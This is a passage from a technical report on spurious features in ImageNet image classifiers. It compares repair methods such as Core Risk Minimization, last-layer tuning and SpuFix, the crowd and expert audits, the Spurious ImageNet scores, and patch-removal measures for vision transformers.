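Here $c$ is the core mask of image $x$, $y$ is the label, $z$ is random noise, and $\ell$ is the error of the network $f_\theta$. The noise falls outside the core mask, as in the test for core accuracy, so training should teach a network that recognizes otters by the water to use the fur instead. If the mask is 1 everywhere, there is no noise and the formula describes ordinary training.

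The inner average covers every possible noise pattern, so the researchers approximated it with one random pattern per image. Networks trained this way overfitted to the noise and did worse on clean images. Leaving the noise out of a random subset of batches, such as half, gave a better balance.

An optional penalty works without noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \big\lVert (1-c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \big\rVert^2$$

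The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ measures how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the penalty is large when small changes to the surroundings would affect the error.

The researchers trained ResNet-50s on the training set of Salient ImageNet-1M and tested them on its test set, which these networks had not seen. The table shows the averages over four runs and the spread between them.

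| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37 ± 0.67 | 52.02 ± 1.95 | 12.12 ± 1.75 | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the mask | 73.74 ± 0.69 | 59.23 ± 6.36 | 11.49 ± 5.67 | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06 ± 0.11 | 54.37 ± 1.66 | 12.37 ± 2.39 | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95 ± 0.19 | 63.86 ± 2.92 | 8.97 ± 2.95 | 0.759 |

With both methods, core accuracy (accuracy with noisy surroundings) rose by almost 12 points, far more than the variation between runs. Clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Spurious accuracy did not rise, so the networks had not just become more resistant to noise everywhere in the image.

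The networks may still have learned only to disregard grainy areas, rather than the surroundings in general, because the grainy areas were always outside the core mask during training. Ordinary photographs have no grainy areas, so the networks could go on using the water as before. The gradient penalty uses clean images, but by itself it raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points, not much more than the spread between runs.

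All these networks were also unusually sensitive to noise. Singla and colleagues wanted to show that the approach is feasible, so they trained for only 15 passes through the data and used no data augmentation. Adding noise to the surroundings lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 22 points and the best one's by 11. The accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 in their comparison of 42 models dropped by only 8 points, though that network had trained on the test images. It is unclear how much Core Risk Minimization would help a network trained with the usual augmentation. Random cropping could in principle be included by cropping the mask along with the image or computing new activation maps for each crop.

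### Tuning the last layer on low-spuriosity images

Wang and colleagues change only a network's last layer, which weights its features. They cite earlier research suggesting that networks already have the features they need to recognize unusual images. For each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature, they take the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity, such as otters on land, for a total of 35,700 images, less than 3 percent of the training set. They compute the features of these images once and then continue training the last layer, which takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

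Tuning stops when the spurious gap, the difference in accuracy between images with strong and weak cues, falls below 5 points. In five models, including ResNets and vision transformers, the gap shrank by 10 to 20 points and validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

Tuning on 100 random images from each of the same classes did not close the gap, so the improvement didn't come from extra training or from the emphasis on these 357 classes. A second comparison used images that the original model had misclassified, as several earlier methods do, and added correctly classified images where a class had fewer than 100 errors. Tuning on these images reduced the gap somewhat more than random images did, but far less than low-spuriosity images did, and validation accuracy dropped substantially. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the errors come from wrong labels and other problems unrelated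 to the cues, which would make the misclassified images unreliable training examples.

The final gap is below 5 points because of the stopping rule. The experiment shows that tuning can shrink the gap this far and how much accuracy is lost. The lower validation accuracy suggests that the gap closed partly because accuracy fell on images with the cue.

Tuning can replace one spurious cue with another. The toy network from earlier in this report mistakes an otter on grass for a marmot, scoring "otter" at 3.2 and "marmot" at 4.0. If tuning on otters on land raised the weight of grass for "otter" from 0.1 to 0.6, the otter score would rise to 4.2 and the network would classify the image correctly. The spurious gap for water would shrink, but the network would now treat grass as evidence for otters.

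### Scoring the repairs with other evidence

Each method is evaluated with the same labels or masks used to train it. Core Risk Minimization uses activation maps from the same robust network for training and testing. If the core masks for "otter" regularly include some riverbank, neither training nor testing adds noise to that part of the bank, so a network that relies on it will score well. Low-spuriosity tuning chooses its training images with the same features that later rank the validation images. A smaller accuracy gap between high- and low-ranked validation images can show that a model depends less on those features, but not that it depends less on context in general.

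An independent test would need object outlines or cue labels that don't come from the robust network, and it would need to alter the images in a different way than training did. Real photographs of objects without their usual cues, and of cues without the object, would be best. Neuhaus collected the second kind. The images used to decide when to stop tuning should also be separate from those used for the final score.

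*Hard ImageNet*, with its hand-drawn outlines and removed objects, comes closest to this for Core Risk Minimization. Moayeri and colleagues fitted new last layers for its 15 classes in several ways, including Core Risk Minimization with the outlines as masks and deep feature reweighting, which trained on equal numbers of images with strong and weak cues (the top and bottom 100 of each class). In the three columns with the object removed, lower is better. The last column uses the RCS formula with the outlines and a noise level of 0.25, and higher is better.

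| Network and last layer | Unaltered | Object gray | Rectangle gray | Rectangle filled | Sensitivity to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ordinary | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 | −0.19 |
| DeiT, Core Risk Minimization | 96.4 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 0.02 |
| DeiT, balanced images | 96.7 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 | −0.20 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 67.4 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-50, Core Risk Minimization | 92.9 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 68.3 | −0.08 |
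| ResNet-50, balanced images | 94.4 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 66.7 | −0.27 |

Core Risk Minimization did best on the noise measure, which resembles its training. On images with the object removed, it helped DeiT by up to 3 points and ResNet-50 hardly at all. This fits the suspicion that the networks mainly learn to cope with noise. Retraining on balanced images lowered accuracy on the altered pictures by 1 to 4 points but did not improve the noise measure. Moayeri and colleagues describe the improvements as considerable, which seems generous. But refitting only the last layer leaves little room for change, so these results don't rule out larger gains from training a whole network.

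Fatima and colleagues tested similar methods on images of objects pasted onto various backgrounds. On the hardest images, with small objects on random backgrounds, a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 16.5 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on pasted images, most of them easy, raised this to 57.6 percent, and refitting the last layer on balanced data raised it to 59.8 percent. A method that gives extra weight to misclassified images reached only 46.5 percent, which agrees with the poor result of tuning on errors. Fine-tuning the network on equal numbers of every kind of image did best, at about 62 percent. In this setting, changing only the last layer did not give the full benefit of balanced data.

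### When a cue lowers accuracy

In 15.7 percent of the 357 classes, models were on average less accurate when the spurious cue was strong. Accuracy for "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower because its cue, the car body, is a core feature of the car classes. Wang and colleagues call this a collision of spurious features. It can easily happen because most spurious features are core for some other class.

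The score formula shows how a cue can count in favor of a class and still hurt it. If feature $k$ has the value $r_k$, it changes the lead of class $A$ over class $B$ by

$$(w_{A,k} - w_{B,k})\, r_k$$

This is negative whenever the feature has a larger weight for $B$ than for $A$, even if its weight for $A$ is positive. In the toy network, grass has a weight of 0.1 for "otter" and 0.6 for "marmot". A grass value of 2 adds 0.2 points to the otter score and 1.2 to the marmot score, which reduces the otter score's lead by 1 point.

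Negative gaps complicate low-spuriosity tuning. For "car wheel", the 100 images with the lowest spuriosity probably show wheels without much of the car. Models already recognize such images well, and more training on them does not directly help with photographs of whole cars. The 5-point target applies to the average gap over all classes, so a large negative gap in one class can cancel a large positive gap in another.

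### Wrong labels and incomplete labels

In the most negative classes, the training images with the highest spuriosity often show another object, such as a car, a monitor or a spider, more prominently than the labeled one. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for label errors at the top of these classes' spuriosity rankings.

They checked the idea with the "Reassessed Labels" (ReaL) from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which can assign several classes to one validation image. Kisel and colleagues report that five annotators reviewed the images that needed checking by hand. By these labels, 14 percent of validation images contain objects from several classes.

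In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80 percent of the top tenth of images by spuriosity had several objects (20 of 25), compared with 8 percent of the bottom tenth (2 of 25). These samples are small because each class has only 50 validation images, but the difference is too large to be an accident. Among all classes with a gap below −20 points, 42 percent of the high-spuriosity images had several objects.

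The absolute figures are probably too low. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who could also consult several models' predictions. They found several classes in 33.3 percent of images, compared with 14.9 percent in ReaL by their count. The difference is partly because they at first labeled every visible object, however small.

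Their results also show that an image with several objects usually isn't mislabeled. The original label was among the correct ones for 15,279 of the 16,666 images with several classes, so it was wrong for 8.3 percent of them, compared with 8.8 percent of the images with a single class. Several objects therefore suggest that a label is incomplete rather than wrong, as when a photograph of a whole car is labeled "car wheel".

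If a model labels such a photograph "sports car", it may be right, but ImageNet's scoring counts the answer as an error. Some of the 54.2-point loss therefore comes from allowing only one correct answer. Scoring the same predictions with ReaL or the newer labels would show how much, but Wang and colleagues don't appear to report this.

### Cropping to the labeled object

For images with a competing object, Wang and colleagues propose cropping the picture to the object the label names. They average the activation maps of the class's core features and keep only the pixels above 0.9. They draw a box around these pixels, enlarge it by 20 percent in each dimension, and extend the shorter side to make a square. For "car wheel", this should leave the wheel and cut away most of the car.

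The threshold can remove every pixel when core features respond to different parts of the object. In the invented otter grid used earlier, the fur and head maps each reach 1, but in different cells, so their average never exceeds 0.7. No pixel would remain unless one first rescaled the averaged map, which the description doesn't mention.

The maps are less reliable outside the top fifth of images, which seriously limits the method here, because an image that needs cropping may show the labeled object small or half hidden and so activate its core features only weakly. The method also can't work for the 15 classes with no core features. The paper shows examples of crops but doesn't appear to report how often they contain the right object, or whether training on them helps. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the maps with segmentation model outputs as those models improve.

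Even an accurate crop may be hard for an existing classifier. When Volkov and colleagues tightly cropped each image to its largest annotated object, the four models trained in the usual supervised way lost 9 to 11 points. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, since any object in the full picture counted as a correct answer. The rest suggests that these models need some of the surroundings, so cropped images may work better as additional training data than as a test.

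### The matchstick and the fireboat

The error analysis of the robust model by Singla and colleagues, which involved no noise, also bears on whether a cue harms or helps. With $s_{\text{wrong}}$ and $s_{\text{right}}$ as the average values of a class's spurious features in the wrongly and correctly assigned images, they calculated

$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{\max(s_{\text{wrong}},\, s_{\text{right}})}$$

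They did the same for the core features. The two results had opposite signs in 101 classes. In 84 of these, or 83 percent (the paper gives 85), the spurious features favored the error.

Part of this imbalance is expected. The model assigns an image to a class only if the class gets a high score. An image without the object will usually have weaker core features, so other features have to raise the score. The 83 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often context causes errors.

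In two photographs mentioned earlier, a cloudy sky led the robust model to mistake a fireboat for an airship, while a flame helped it recognize a match mostly outside the frame. Ordinary networks also use this cue. Adding noise to the region of a spurious feature for "matchstick", presumably the flame, made a ResNet-50 misclassify 28 more of 65 photographs. Removing every spurious feature might correct the fireboat error, but it would also remove the best evidence for the match. Singla and colleagues warn against this and recommend deciding class by class whether to remove spurious features.

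Core Risk Minimization is meant to allow for such cases, since an image without visible core features can have a mask of 1 everywhere and so receive no noise. But the researchers' experiments used the core maps for every training image, so even a photograph with almost no matchstick gets a core mask, and the noise may cover the flame. Low-spuriosity tuning has a similar problem if the 100 selected images show unlit matches. So does SpuFix, Neuhaus's method of canceling a spurious feature's positive contribution to a class score, if it is applied to the flame. To decide whether to remove a cue, one would have to compare the photographs in which it misleads the classifier with those in which the object is too hidden to recognize without it.

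## A second audit by experts, tested on photographs without the object

Crowd workers judged whether a pattern is part of the object, but not whether the pattern alone can make a classifier predict the class. This is the main objection to the crowd audit from Neuhaus and colleagues at the University of Tübingen. A water feature may slightly raise the score of every swimming otter, but it is harmless as long as the network doesn't predict "otter" for an empty river. In 2023 they searched ImageNet for cues strong enough to cause such errors and tested their findings on real photographs that show the cue but not the object.

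They also write that the noise tests found no significant difference between core and spurious regions, which matches the 2021 averages but not the 2022 results for ResNet-50. The main objection holds in both cases, because adding noise to an otter doesn't remove it from the picture.

### Harmful spurious features

A cue, such as a bird feeder, is correlated with a class if it often appears in images with an object of that class but can also appear without one. The cue becomes spurious when a classifier uses it as evidence for the class. It is harmful if it is enough to trigger the prediction when the object is absent.

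A harmful cue can take two forms. In one, called "spurious class extension", the classifier predicts class $k$ on $C_k \cup S$ instead of only on $C_k$. About 15 percent of ImageNet's hummingbird training images show a bird feeder, and another 15 percent show part of one. Classifiers trained on these images label photographs of feeders "hummingbird" even when there is no bird. Test accuracy can't reveal this error because feeders aren't among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the classifier isn't tested on photographs of feeders without birds.

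A "spurious shared feature" is a cue that classes $k$ and $l$ share but that appears more often with $k$. The classifier then predicts $k$ on $C_l \cap S$. For example, water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more of the fireboat training images show them, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". These errors do lower test accuracy, in this case for "fountain".

The feeder causes both kinds of error. Parts of it mimic flowers, and flowers are common in pictures of bees. Four classifiers predicted "hummingbird" for two photographs of bees on a feeder, although the correct label, "bee", is an ImageNet class.

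### From single features to components

The researchers used a ResNet-50 again, but adversarial training had made this one robust to several kinds of small image changes, not only to those of limited Euclidean length. For class $k$, they multiply each of the 2,048 feature values $\phi(x)$ by its weight for the class:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ are the contributions that add up to the class score, apart from a constant $b_k$. The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The points are the contribution vectors of the class's training images, and the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Component $l$ adds the following amount to the score of image $x$:

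$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average $\bar\psi_k$ in direction $v_l$. The first factor, the sum of the entries of $v_l$, converts this distance into points of the class score. The whole score is then

$$f_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j \bar\psi_{k,j} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

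where the first two terms are the same for every image.

The term $\sum_j \bar\psi_{k,j}$ is nearly the sum of all the feature importances in the crowd audit, except that the crowd audit averaged over the images predicted as the class, while this average covers the images labeled with it. So the crowd audit ranked the parts of the average, and the components describe how images differ from it. A ranking by importance can easily miss a feeder that appears in 15 percent of the images, because it adds little to the average even though it causes a lot of variation. No component would represent a cue that was equally strong in every image, because the cue would only raise the constant.

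### An example with two features

Suppose only two features vary among four hummingbird photographs, one for red things and one for glass. The bird adds the same amount to every score, so the table leaves that amount out. The numbers are invented, and the second and third columns are already multiplied by the weights.

| Photograph | Red | Glass | Total | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
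| Red glass feeder | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Open sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Red flowers | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Window | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the average from each photograph, multiplying the differences and adding them up over the four photographs gives the matrix

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 8.72 & 5.04 \\ 5.04 & 5.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

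Its eigenvectors are $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$, with eigenvalue 12.5, and $v_2 = (0.6, -0.8)$, with eigenvalue 2. Most of the variation is therefore in the first direction, where red and glass rise together.

The feeder differs from the average by (2.0, 1.5). Its distance along $v_1$ is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5. The entries of $v_1$ sum to 1.4, so component 1 adds 1.4 × 2.5 = 3.5 points, and the total is 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.0. Component 2 contrasts red with glass. Its entries almost cancel, so it hardly affects the score.

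Someone who inspected only the red feature would see a mix of feeders and flowers. Component 1 singles out the feeder because it requires both features.

### Synthesizing an image for each component

To see what a component responds to, the researchers start from a uniformly gray image and change it to make $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as large as possible. The change may have a Euclidean length of at most 30, about 0.08 per pixel value if spread evenly over the image. The crowd audit's feature attacks instead started from a photograph that already activated the feature strongly. Starting from gray shows whether the network produces the cue by itself or only enhances one that is already there.

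The synthetic image for the second component of "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird. Neuhaus and colleagues report that it adds 9.7 points to the class score, compared with 7.5 for the strongest training photograph, and that the network's confidence in "hummingbird" rounds to 100 percent.

To shorten the list, the researchers synthesize images only for the 128 components with the greatest variance and keep the ten whose images get the highest probability for the class. They synthesize each image to increase one component, without optimizing for the class probability, so a high probability suggests that the component is enough to trigger the prediction. This step removes weak cues before human review.

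### One researcher, 13 hours

A machine-learning researcher then reviewed all 1,000 classes. For each component, the researcher saw the synthetic image and the five training images with the highest component values, each with a heatmap. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object.

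The expert audit took about 45 seconds per class, or less than five seconds per component, and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The crowd workers spent about 45 seconds on a single class-feature pair and more than 300 hours in total.

The researcher marked 337 of the 10,000 components as spurious. A second person checked those and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. (The conference version of the paper gives 230 classes, without explaining the difference.) The second person knew that a colleague had already marked every component on the list, so the low rejection rate is only modest evidence of accuracy. At this speed the researcher probably missed some cues, which the second check couldn't recover, so the list is likely to be more reliable about what it includes than about what it leaves out.

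### Why 233 and 357 classes are not rival estimates

The expert audit found about half as many spurious features as the crowd audit, in fewer classes. The two audits differ at almost every step, so the smaller number is not necessarily a correction of the larger one.

| | Crowd audit | Expert audit |
|---|---|---|
| What people label | Single features | Combinations of features, computed separately for each class |
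| Candidates per class | 5 | 10 |
| How candidates are chosen | Largest average contribution | High variance, then a synthetic image that the network assigns to the class |
| Labelers | Five online workers, majority vote | One researcher, then a second who must agree |
| Question | Is the pattern part of the object? | Do the synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps all show something other than the object? |
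| Spurious | 630 of 5,000 pairs | 322 of 10,000 components |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The stricter question lowers the expert count, while the larger number of candidates raises it. The 233 classes are also not simply the worst of the 357. Neuhaus and colleagues later built a test set from 100 of their classes, and they list 46 of these for which the crowd audit reported no spurious feature, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". The list seems to include "bullet train" by mistake, because crowd workers had judged that class's most important feature spurious.

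The other 54 or 55 classes are on both lists. If the audits were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 36 classes, so they agree more than chance would predict but far from completely. The audits may also have found different cues in the same class. Together, the lists contain at least 402 classes. Both counts depend on how many candidates people inspected, so neither is an estimate of how many classes have a spurious feature of any kind.

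### Components compared with neurons

The two audits also used different networks, which makes it hard to tell whether components are better than single features. The researchers therefore calculated the top five components for each class in the crowd audit's robust network and compared them with the five features the workers had labeled.

To test how much the five candidates for a class overlap, the researchers represented each candidate by its five strongest training photographs. For each photograph, they measured the distance to the most similar photograph of each of the other four candidates, which gives 100,000 distances over all classes. By all three measures of image similarity they used, the components' photographs were more varied than the features'. The researchers caution that two of these measures were designed for altered versions of the same image, so large distances may not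 mean much.

Counting exact duplicates avoids that problem. Five candidates form ten pairs, and each pair can have up to five photographs in common, so a class can have up to 50 duplicates. The three worst classes had 28, 24 and 24 duplicates with single features, and 10, 8 and 5 with components. Three of the features for "badger" had the same five photographs, so workers gave 15 answers to practically the same question.

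Four of the five features for "groom" had very similar photographs and heatmaps, but workers labeled three of them spurious and one core. Three of those four votes were three to two. These inconsistent labels support the worry that many close votes could have gone either way. The components for the same class separate the bride, the ceiling with its lights, and trees and bushes. For "king snake", where workers labeled all five features core, one component responds to hands.

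Components can also overlap. Two of those for "English foxhound" represent the same white fence, though the single features' heatmaps mostly missed the fence and covered the dog.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that components reveal more spurious features even by the crowd audit's looser standard. The examples make this plausible, but the researchers don't report how many components crowd workers would have judged spurious. The evidence for greater variety is solid, and it means less wasted labeling. But a single component may respond to more than one cue. When the researchers searched for photographs that activate the feeder component, many of the results showed red flowers.

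### Photographs of the cue without the object

The researchers next looked for real photographs in OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures. For a given component, they sorted the pictures by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and took the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that didn't show the object but were also assigned to the class by three ordinary classifiers (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B). This left between 77 photographs ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car", where the cue is graffiti) for the components they illustrate.

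In the published examples, the network's confidence in "hummingbird" was 78 to 94 percent for ten photographs of feeders. Its confidence in "freight car" was 79 to 97 percent for graffiti, and in "koala" 36 to 74 percent for plants. Ten photographs of water jets got 53 to 84 percent for "fireboat", while two of five randomly chosen training photographs from the fireboat class got only 12 and 2 percent. The network can therefore be more confident in "fireboat" for a photograph of a jet without a boat than for one of an actual fireboat.

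This search produced the test set Spurious ImageNet, which has 100 classes with one cue each and 75 photographs per cue, or 7,500 in total. Two people had to agree that each photograph shows the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the class.

The set contains only photographs that produced classifier errors, so it can't show how often a flag leads to a prediction of "flagpole" in ordinary photographs. The researchers also collected ten photographs for each of three classes without using predictions or components to choose them. These showed bird feeders, US flags without poles, and the buildings and canals that usually surround gondolas. The robust network predicted the missing object in 21 of the 30. The sample is small and the cues are strong, but it shows that the errors also occur in photographs that weren't selected for them.

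In another experiment, an image-generating diffusion model added a cue to existing photographs. Adding graffiti changed the robust network's prediction to "freight car", though the edited picture contained no part of a freight car. The network's own gradients guided the editing, so this is weaker evidence than unedited photographs.

### The spurious score

The score for a class compares its photographs in Spurious ImageNet with its 50 ordinary validation images. It is the area under the curve, or AUC, which equals the probability that a random validation image $x^+$ gets a higher probability for the class than a random photograph $x^-$ of the cue alone:

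$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x^+) > p_k(x^-)\big)$$

A classifier that doesn't rely on the cue should score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust network scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually assigned a higher "flagpole" probability to a flag without a pole than to a real flagpole. The mean over all 100 classes was 0.630.

Neuhaus and colleagues scored more than 70 classifiers. The table shows the mean AUC for architectures they tested with different training data. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

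| Architecture | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| DeiT3-S (transformer) | 0.851 | 0.845 | not tested |
| Swin-B (transformer) | not tested | 0.877 | 0.808 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved the score considerably in most cases, though not for DeiT3-S. A likely reason for the improvement is that flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so the network learns to tell them apart from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas.

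The last column is harder to interpret because a network with 21,000 classes can assign a photograph of a flag to "flag", which lowers the probability of "flagpole" even if the network still uses the flag as evidence for a pole. Some of the drop after fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes may come from losing alternatives such as "flag". The paper's text lists Swin among the architectures whose scores fall during fine-tuning, but Swin's scores rise in the paper's own figures.

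Other large datasets had mixed effects. An EfficientNet-B5 improved from 0.829 to 0.924 with 300 million extra images, and a CLIP transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.912. But a ResNet-50 also trained on 100 million Flickr images scored 0.804, compared with 0.851 for one trained on ImageNet alone.

Transformers and convolutional networks showed no clear difference. A ViT-B and a ResNet-50 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy scored 0.850 and 0.851. This adds to the doubts about the noise test's ranking, which had put transformers behind. More accurate models tended to score higher, with exceptions such as ResNet-101, which is more accurate than ResNet-50 but scored only 0.748. Scores for the ordinary models trained only on ImageNet-1k ranged from 0.748 to 0.882, so they depend on more than the training data.

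The two adversarially trained networks scored lowest. One was used to select the photographs, which puts it at a disadvantage, but the other, the crowd audit's robust network, was not, and it still scored only 0.651. The scores of the three ordinary classifiers used in the selection may also be too low. The effect seems small for ConvNeXt, since the B version was used in the selection and the L version wasn't, yet their scores are almost equal.

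### What a high score can hide

The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every real quill got 99 percent and every page of handwriting got 90 percent, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though the classifier would predict "quill" for every page. Similarly, a ConvNeXt-L first trained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.93 for "quill" but still predicted "quill" for 71 percent of the photographs without one (76 percent according to a figure caption). For "puck", it was wrong on all 75 photographs without one. The share of wrong predictions would be a useful second measure, but the paper reports it for only a few classes.

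That measure would share a weakness with the Hard ImageNet tests, since "flagpole" may be the best class available for a photograph of a flag. The photographs of bees on feeders are more convincing than those of empty feeders, because a correct answer was available. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) shows similar failures, in which an ImageNet object is clearly visible but the model predicts an absent class because of another object that has no ImageNet class. In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein avoided the forced choice by testing multimodal models on the same 100 classes, as did Hosseini and colleagues.

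### SpuFix

The components can also be used to repair a classifier without retraining it. The method, SpuFix, removes the positive contributions of the spurious components $\mathcal{S}_k$, so the new score is $f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x), 0\}$. In the two-feature example, the feeder's contribution would fall from 7.0 points to the class average of 3.5, so some of the cue's effect remains. To apply SpuFix to other networks, the researchers find the direction in each network's own weighted features that varies most closely with the original component over the class's training images. SpuFix raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. The AUC of stronger models rose less, for example from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5 and from 0.921 to 0.927 for BEiT-L, and their accuracy hardly changed. Some of the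 improvement results from the test's design, because the researchers used the same components to help select the test photographs. However, on the 30 photographs collected without the components, the robust network's wrong predictions also fell, from 21 to 7. Fatima and colleagues point out that it is less clear how well such repairs work when the object's size or position changes.

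## Replacing the annotators with automatic methods

Both audits relied on people to interpret and label each feature. Wang and colleagues write that programs could do this work when keeping costs low is the priority. Researchers have since automated several parts of it, mostly in separate projects, and some of their methods don't need labeled features.

### Comparing activation maps with object outlines

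The crowd workers mainly compared a red area with the outline of an object. A segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture, could supply the outline, and a program could then make the comparison. If $o$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share of an activation map $m$ that lies on the object is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{p,q} m_{p,q}\, o_{p,q}}{\sum_{p,q} m_{p,q}}$$

The values in the invented fur map from the otter example add up to 2.6. If the outline covers every active cell except the one with value 0.3, the share inside the outline is 2.3 / 2.6, or 88 percent. The program could average this share over many images and call the feature core if the average is above one half.

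Such a rule always assigns the same label given the same images, and it can check all 1,300 training images of a class instead of five. But it uses the same coarse maps as the workers did, so a feature that responds to the rock under an ibex's feet could still be mislabeled. An outline drawn around a cougar also includes the wires in front of it. The class "valley" has no object to outline, and a segmentation model given the word "plate" will probably outline the dish, the same mistake the workers made. The outlines may also depend on context, just as object detectors sometimes detect objects that an algorithm has painted out of the image.

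### Removing one patch at a time

Activation maps show where a feature is active, but a classifier may get its evidence from elsewhere in the image. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure the evidence directly in the model under study. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, cuts an image into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Because the network accepts any number of tokens, researchers can leave one out instead of painting over its patch, which avoids the problem with black patches.

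The researchers remove each token in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. If the probability is 0.90 with all tokens and 0.78 without token $k$, the influence of that token is $\Delta_k = 0.12$. They then compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box with those outside it, using two indices:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ outside}}{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ inside}} \qquad\qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ outside}}{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ inside}}$$

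A value above 1 means that the surroundings have more influence than the object. If an image has only eight patches, the three inside the box might have influences of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, and the five outside 0.15, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and −0.02. The averages are 0.07 inside and 0.03 outside, so the average index is 0.43. This doesn't show that one patch outside the box, perhaps with a watermark on it, has more influence than any patch inside it. The maximum index does, because it is 0.15 / 0.12 = 1.25.

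Kang and colleagues applied the indices to ImageNet's validation images, except 11,221 whose boxes cover more than 160 of the 196 patches. They compared three networks with the same architecture. One learned from labels in the usual way. The other two first learned without labels, DINO by matching the outputs of two copies of the network and MAE by filling in missing patches. The table shows the average indices for the 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

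| Index and images | Ordinary training | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, all correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum, at least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average, all correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average, at least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO relies least on the surroundings even though its architecture is the same, so the training method matters here. The researchers also conclude that the networks rely less on context in images they classify correctly. The average index shows the opposite for two of the three networks, and the maximum index supports the conclusion mainly for small objects. With ordinary training and boxes of 121 to 160 patches, the maximum index is higher for correctly classified images (0.51) than for the others (0.39).

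Object size distorts the maximum index. If a box covers 20 of the 196 patches and influence is random, the most influential patch would fall outside the box 90 percent of the time. With a box of 140 patches, this would happen 29 percent of the time. The method also misses evidence that is spread out. If water fills 80 patches, removing one leaves 79, so the probability of "otter" may hardly change even if the network depends entirely on the water.

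Still, the results partly agree with the crowd audit. For each network, Kang and colleagues list the ten classes with the highest maximum index among correctly classified images. The three lists contain 17 different classes, and five of them (space bar, puck, balance beam, volleyball and miniskirt) are among the 15 for which workers judged all five features spurious. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.3 classes. Small objects may explain some of the agreement, since they are common in those 15 classes and also raise the index.

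### What a bounding box leaves out

The indices measure reliance on anything outside the box, which Kang and colleagues describe as a proxy for reliance on spurious features. They looked through several hundred images with high values and found that the boxes were often the cause. In one picture of rapeseed the box covers a few plants, and in another it covers the whole field. Some balls fit into a single patch. Pictures of "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can be almost identical, but only the "space bar" box excludes the other keys.

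A box around a diagonal or thin object also contains a lot of background, which then counts as core. To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the calculation with precise outlines for 12,419 images. Most values changed by less than 0.05, though some changed much more. Neither boxes nor precise outlines can separate a watermark from the object it is printed across.

This method still relies on earlier human work, because people drew ImageNet's bounding boxes. It also doesn't name the cue, so someone has to look at the influential patches to find out that they show a watermark or a hockey player.

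### Naming features with generated images

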